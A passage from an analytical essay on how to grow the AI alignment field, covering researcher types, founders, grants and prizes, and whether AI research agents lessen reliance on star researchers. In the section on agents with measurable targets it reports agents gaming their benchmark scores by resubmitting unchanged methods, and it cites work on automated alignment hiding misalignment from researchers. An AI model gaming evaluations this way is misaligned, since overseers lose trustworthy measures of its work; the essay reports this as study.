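Drawing on 31 earlier interviews by MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) sorted researchers into three types. Connectors (their examples include Christiano and Hubinger) form new ideas about what the problem is and how to study it. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at large AI companies most wanted Iterators, and organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors. One interviewee complained of many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

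Teams still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents take over routine experiments. These are impressions from interviews, and nobody has checked how well the 2024 predictions held up.

What employers want may also differ from what the field needs. Most small organisations grew up around one Connector's idea, so they have little use for a second Connector with a different idea. A training programme that follows employers' demand will therefore mostly produce people to carry out existing plans, even if the field needs new ones.

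### Backing new group leaders and founders

If each small organisation has room for only one Connector, employing more Connectors requires more organisations. New groups also create jobs and, if their leaders can supervise, add mentors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, makes a broader case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), while acknowledging an obvious conflict of interest. He estimates that applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and those from would-be participants even faster. The number of people doing research, by his estimate, is growing by only 25% a year, which would make the field six times as large in eight years. Kidd writes of making it 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year.

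Kidd thinks the field holds founders back in two ways. It gives researchers more status, and often more pay and better access to advisers, than people who build organisations. It also attracts cautious, theoretical people, who are the most likely to worry about AI, whereas starting an organisation requires a tolerance for risk. Some grant-makers have also deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations for fear of diluting the field. Kidd does not share this fear, because programmes and funders can keep their standards high however many weak applicants they get.

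Oliver Habryka, whose complaint about MATS participants comes from the same exchange, doubts that standards would hold. He argues that people who feel unfairly excluded have a reason to learn what selectors look for and imitate it, and that this imitation makes every signal of quality less informative. Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025, but Habryka's theory also predicts such a fall.

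Habryka also objects that founders in this field get no useful feedback from a market. A company that sells bad software loses customers, but an organisation that does useless alignment research can keep its donors for years. Its founder therefore needs an unusually good understanding of the problem. Habryka expects many young founders who lack that understanding to end up selling training environments to large AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become profitable and that more start-ups would follow.

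The two men disagree about how much good the 150 organisations have done, so counting them can't settle this. Henry Manne's success as an organiser in law and economics gives Kidd some support. But lawyers and economists could judge the work Manne promoted by standards that already existed.

MATS reports that around 10% of its former participants have co-founded an organisation or research team, more than 30 in all. One is Apollo Research. MATS quotes its head, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. His statement is more direct evidence of what MATS added than its employment figures are, though he is a grateful former participant who became a mentor there. In autumn 2026 MATS added a separate track for founders and people who want to build up the field.

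### Backing outsiders and rival approaches

New groups add little variety if they all pursue the same few ideas. Most training is too short to encourage anything else. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows, who have four months to produce something public, and Nanda writes in the description of his MATS stream that he looks for problems that can be studied on today's models. These are sensible ways to teach a beginner, but the Anthropic fellowship would end long before anyone could expect results on one of Wentworth's hard problems.

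Longer grants might help. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on ordinary NIH grants. HHMI gives longer and freer support and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. An early version of the study compared 73 people whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *make better science less limits longer time*, 2009). The HHMI investigators went on to publish highly cited papers at a much higher rate.

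HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and its judges may have seen promise that the comparison could not control for. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* suggests that the effect may be too large to be true. Prestige is probably not the main explanation, since an HHMI appointment raised citations to a scientist's earlier papers only slightly and briefly. Nintil also doubts that the approach would scale, because HHMI supports a narrow elite, and notes that Azoulay himself was unsure it would. The doubt is greater in alignment, where a funder would have to pick people without a long record of good work and then, several years later, tell a productive failure from an unproductive one.

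Yudkowsky is somewhat more hopeful about paying large sums to people after they have done good work. Funders wouldn't have to predict who will succeed, and outsiders could ignore what the field's leaders favour, so fewer of them might be deterred from entering. But they would have to support themselves until they were paid, which is easier for a professor than for a recent graduate. Funders would also need judges who can recognise good work, and Yudkowsky thinks the field has hardly any.

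Prizes are the most common form of payment after the fact. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied what happened to research topics after someone who worked on them won a prize. Their data cover 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years beforehand. Ten years after the prize, the differences were:

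| | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | +40% |
| Citations per year | +33% |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | +37% |
| Stars (the top 5% of the discipline by citations) | +47% |

Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. Topics grew more when the prize honoured recent work, belonged to a single discipline or came with money. Extra research funding did not seem to cause the growth, at least among the 2,853 topics with available NIH records.

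Jin and colleagues describe these results as correlations. A prize committee may notice that a topic is about to take off before its growth is measurable, and matching topics on past growth cannot correct for that. They also counted every topic on which a winner had written at least ten papers, about four per award, and some of these may have had little to do with the prize. As with the German departments, part of the gap may come from scientists who moved from the comparison topics to the prizewinning ones. A young field might benefit from gaining people at another field's expense. But a prize for alignment work that is already popular would probably draw more people to that work, so a funder who wants rival approaches would have to reward neglected ones.

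Most of these questions could be answered with records that funders and programmes already keep or could easily start keeping:

| Option | What would make it fail | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring established scientists | They apply familiar tools to side issues, or leave when the money ends | Ratings of their work by alignment researchers who don't know who wrote it; the share still in the field three years after the grant |
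| Training juniors | The trainees would have done as well anyway, or nobody can supervise them afterwards | Careers of people just above and just below the cut-off for admission; the share who supervise others after five years |
| Backing founders | New groups repeat existing work, drift into commercial products, or take senior people from better teams | Work of groups that won funding compared with those that narrowly missed it; where their staff came from and how the old teams fared |
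| Long grants that tolerate failure | Holders lose their way without feedback, or would have succeeded on ordinary grants | Results after five to ten years for equally rated applicants, some given long grants and others short ones by lottery |
| Prizes for finished work | Judges reward what is already popular, or entrants abandon more valuable work | Growth of the winning topics compared with those of the runners-up; what the new entrants worked on before |

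## Whether AI researchers make scarce people matter less

Fellowships, grants and prizes are meant to add people to the field, but much of the work in an alignment project no longer needs a person. AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code) can now propose a training method, test it and try again. If agents can do everything researchers do, the field should depend less on any one researcher. But if agents only replace the people who run experiments, the field may depend more on those who choose the problems and judge the results.

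An invented example shows how the dependence could move. Suppose a field has five senior researchers and ten juniors. Each project takes two months of a senior's time, to choose the problem and judge the results, and ten months of a junior's. The ten juniors can finish 12 projects a year, which needs only 24 of the seniors' 60 available months. Agents then take over the juniors' work at almost no cost:

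| | Projects per year | Lost without one senior | Lost without one junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Agents run the experiments | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Agents also choose and judge | Limited by computing power | Almost none | 0 |

The middle row is the worrying case because the field produces more than before but loses a fifth of its output with each senior researcher who leaves.

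People who can supervise alignment research are already scarce, so senior researchers probably have little spare time. Agents would then add projects only if they needed less supervision than junior researchers do, which is not certain. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon, and that researchers who read through them often came away with the wrong impression.

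### Agents with a measurable target

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared agents with alignment researchers directly. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days looking for a way to train the behavior out of a small open model. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and see the scores. It could also see what the other four had tried.

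Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

For example, raising a model's score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so that a method could not make up for failing one by excelling at another. Closing 81% of one gap and 1% of another gives an ordinary average of 41%, but a geometric mean of 9%. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

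The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% in simulated audits. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 human researchers, who each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

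The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities. Anyone who had run such an idea once would have noticed the problem and might have fixed it. So the result is better evidence for the value of easy trial and error than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

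Thirty agent runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that started without one. But all the agents had read the literature, so they were already using other people's ideas, and they used them in much the same way. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach, which built on an earlier paper. If that approach had a hidden flaw, running more copies of the same agent would not have exposed it, just as adding people with the same training does little to correct a mistake they share.

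The agents could work this way only because people had already decided that these ten failures mattered and found good ways to measure them. The tests had to be chosen carefully, because improving a model on a single benchmark did not carry over to other situations. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. If nobody had noticed a failure, the agents would have nothing to optimise. Agents can also cheat to raise their scores, which Chen and colleagues detected in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method that might score higher by chance.

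In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. As in the later experiment, the problem was open, but the agents had a score to measure their progress.

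### Judging proposals without a score

Much of alignment research has no such number. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing this kind of work to agents could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive them, because people and agents may miss the same errors.

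Choosing which project to start is a task of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do it as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. For each pair, the model had to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

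Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, and no other model did detectably better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have got 77%. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

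Some of the models' errors came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told raters not to do. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If its overall score was measured in the same way, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. A low score on this test may therefore reflect a bias that developers could correct rather than a complete lack of judgement.

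The 77% says something about the experts too. It applies only to the clearest cases, and to agreement between researchers, which is not the same as being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each identify it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

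Solving for *p* gives:

| Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied chance that each researcher is right |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the benchmark | 77% | 87% |

The last column may overstate how often the researchers are right, because they could also agree by sharing false beliefs. For an ordinary pair of proposals (top row), they agreed hardly more often than if they had tossed coins.

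The researchers disagreed partly because they were rushed. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that the test allowed for a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal, which more time would probably prevent. But 23% came from different expectations about how well techniques would work, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Disagreements like these are typical of a young field. They also limit what the test can measure, because a model or star researcher with better judgement than the raters would lose points wherever they disagreed with the raters.

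### Choosing experiments

The best model does much better when experiments decide who was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate model wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

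Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically have needed about 17. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that the model was more efficient, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

This is consistent with the results on judging proposals, mainly because the two tasks require different kinds of judgement. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, but that is not the main reason for the difference. The older Opus 5 was near chance at judging proposals, even though it was already about level with the experts on the four of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems for which they report a separate figure. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, somebody had already chosen the problem, and the model saw a score after each experiment, so a bad choice used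 some computing time but gave the model useful information. A researcher comparing two proposals gets no such feedback, and has to decide which problem matters as well as which plan would work. A model could be very good at finding the quickest way to lower an error rate but unable to tell whether that error matters.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scores from two models on four of the problems. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the fall could be chance. The best human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. But there was no sign that the humans were more inventive. Neither the experts' submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature.

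### Whether judgement becomes the scarce input

AI agents could make stars matter more if some people choose problems much better than their colleagues and the field can tell who they are. Once experiments are easy to run, a single problem can occupy hundreds of agents, whether it was chosen well or badly. None of these studies compared exceptional researchers with ordinary ones, so none tested the first condition. The 53% agreement is discouraging about the second, because researchers who can hardly agree on which proposal is better may not agree on whose choices to trust. The agents could then end up working for whoever has the greatest reputation.

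The opposite conclusion is that models will learn judgement as well, so stars will matter less. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Fable 5's score on the proposals rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on improving how people evaluate research. Being able to run many experiments also makes some judgement unnecessary. For example, a talent for picking the best of twenty methods is much less valuable to someone whose agents can try all twenty and measure which worked.

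If models learn judgement from ordinary experts' preferences, they will at best spread ordinary judgement more widely. That would help newcomers who have no good supervisor, but it would not replace a star who sees what most experts miss. *TastyBench* instead uses the speed at which papers gather citations. This measure needs no experts, but it favours work that is already becoming popular. Models also still fall short on ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

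For now, AI agents make people more replaceable in work where an experiment quickly gives a trustworthy score. There is no comparable evidence that they do so in choosing problems. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. If they are right, agents could do a great deal of good before progress was limited by anyone's judgement about what to work on. Critics who think the field has chosen the wrong problems would expect to reach that limit much sooner.

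Agents could help to settle the matter by carrying out the proposals that people now only rate. Suppose well-known researchers, less experienced ones and several models all ranked the same hundred proposals, and agents then ran every one:

| Who predicts the results best | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A few people, by a wide margin | Judgement is scarce, and stars matter more |
| Models, or models and people about equally | Judgement can be automated, and stars matter less |
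| Nobody, beyond chance | The number and variety of attempts matter more than who chooses them |

This would only test who can tell what will work. To test who can tell what is important, the same groups could predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, and others could check the predictions once those models exist. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to make such predictions from the records of earlier generations. Researchers could make their own predictions from the same records, which would show whether anyone is consistently better than the trained model.
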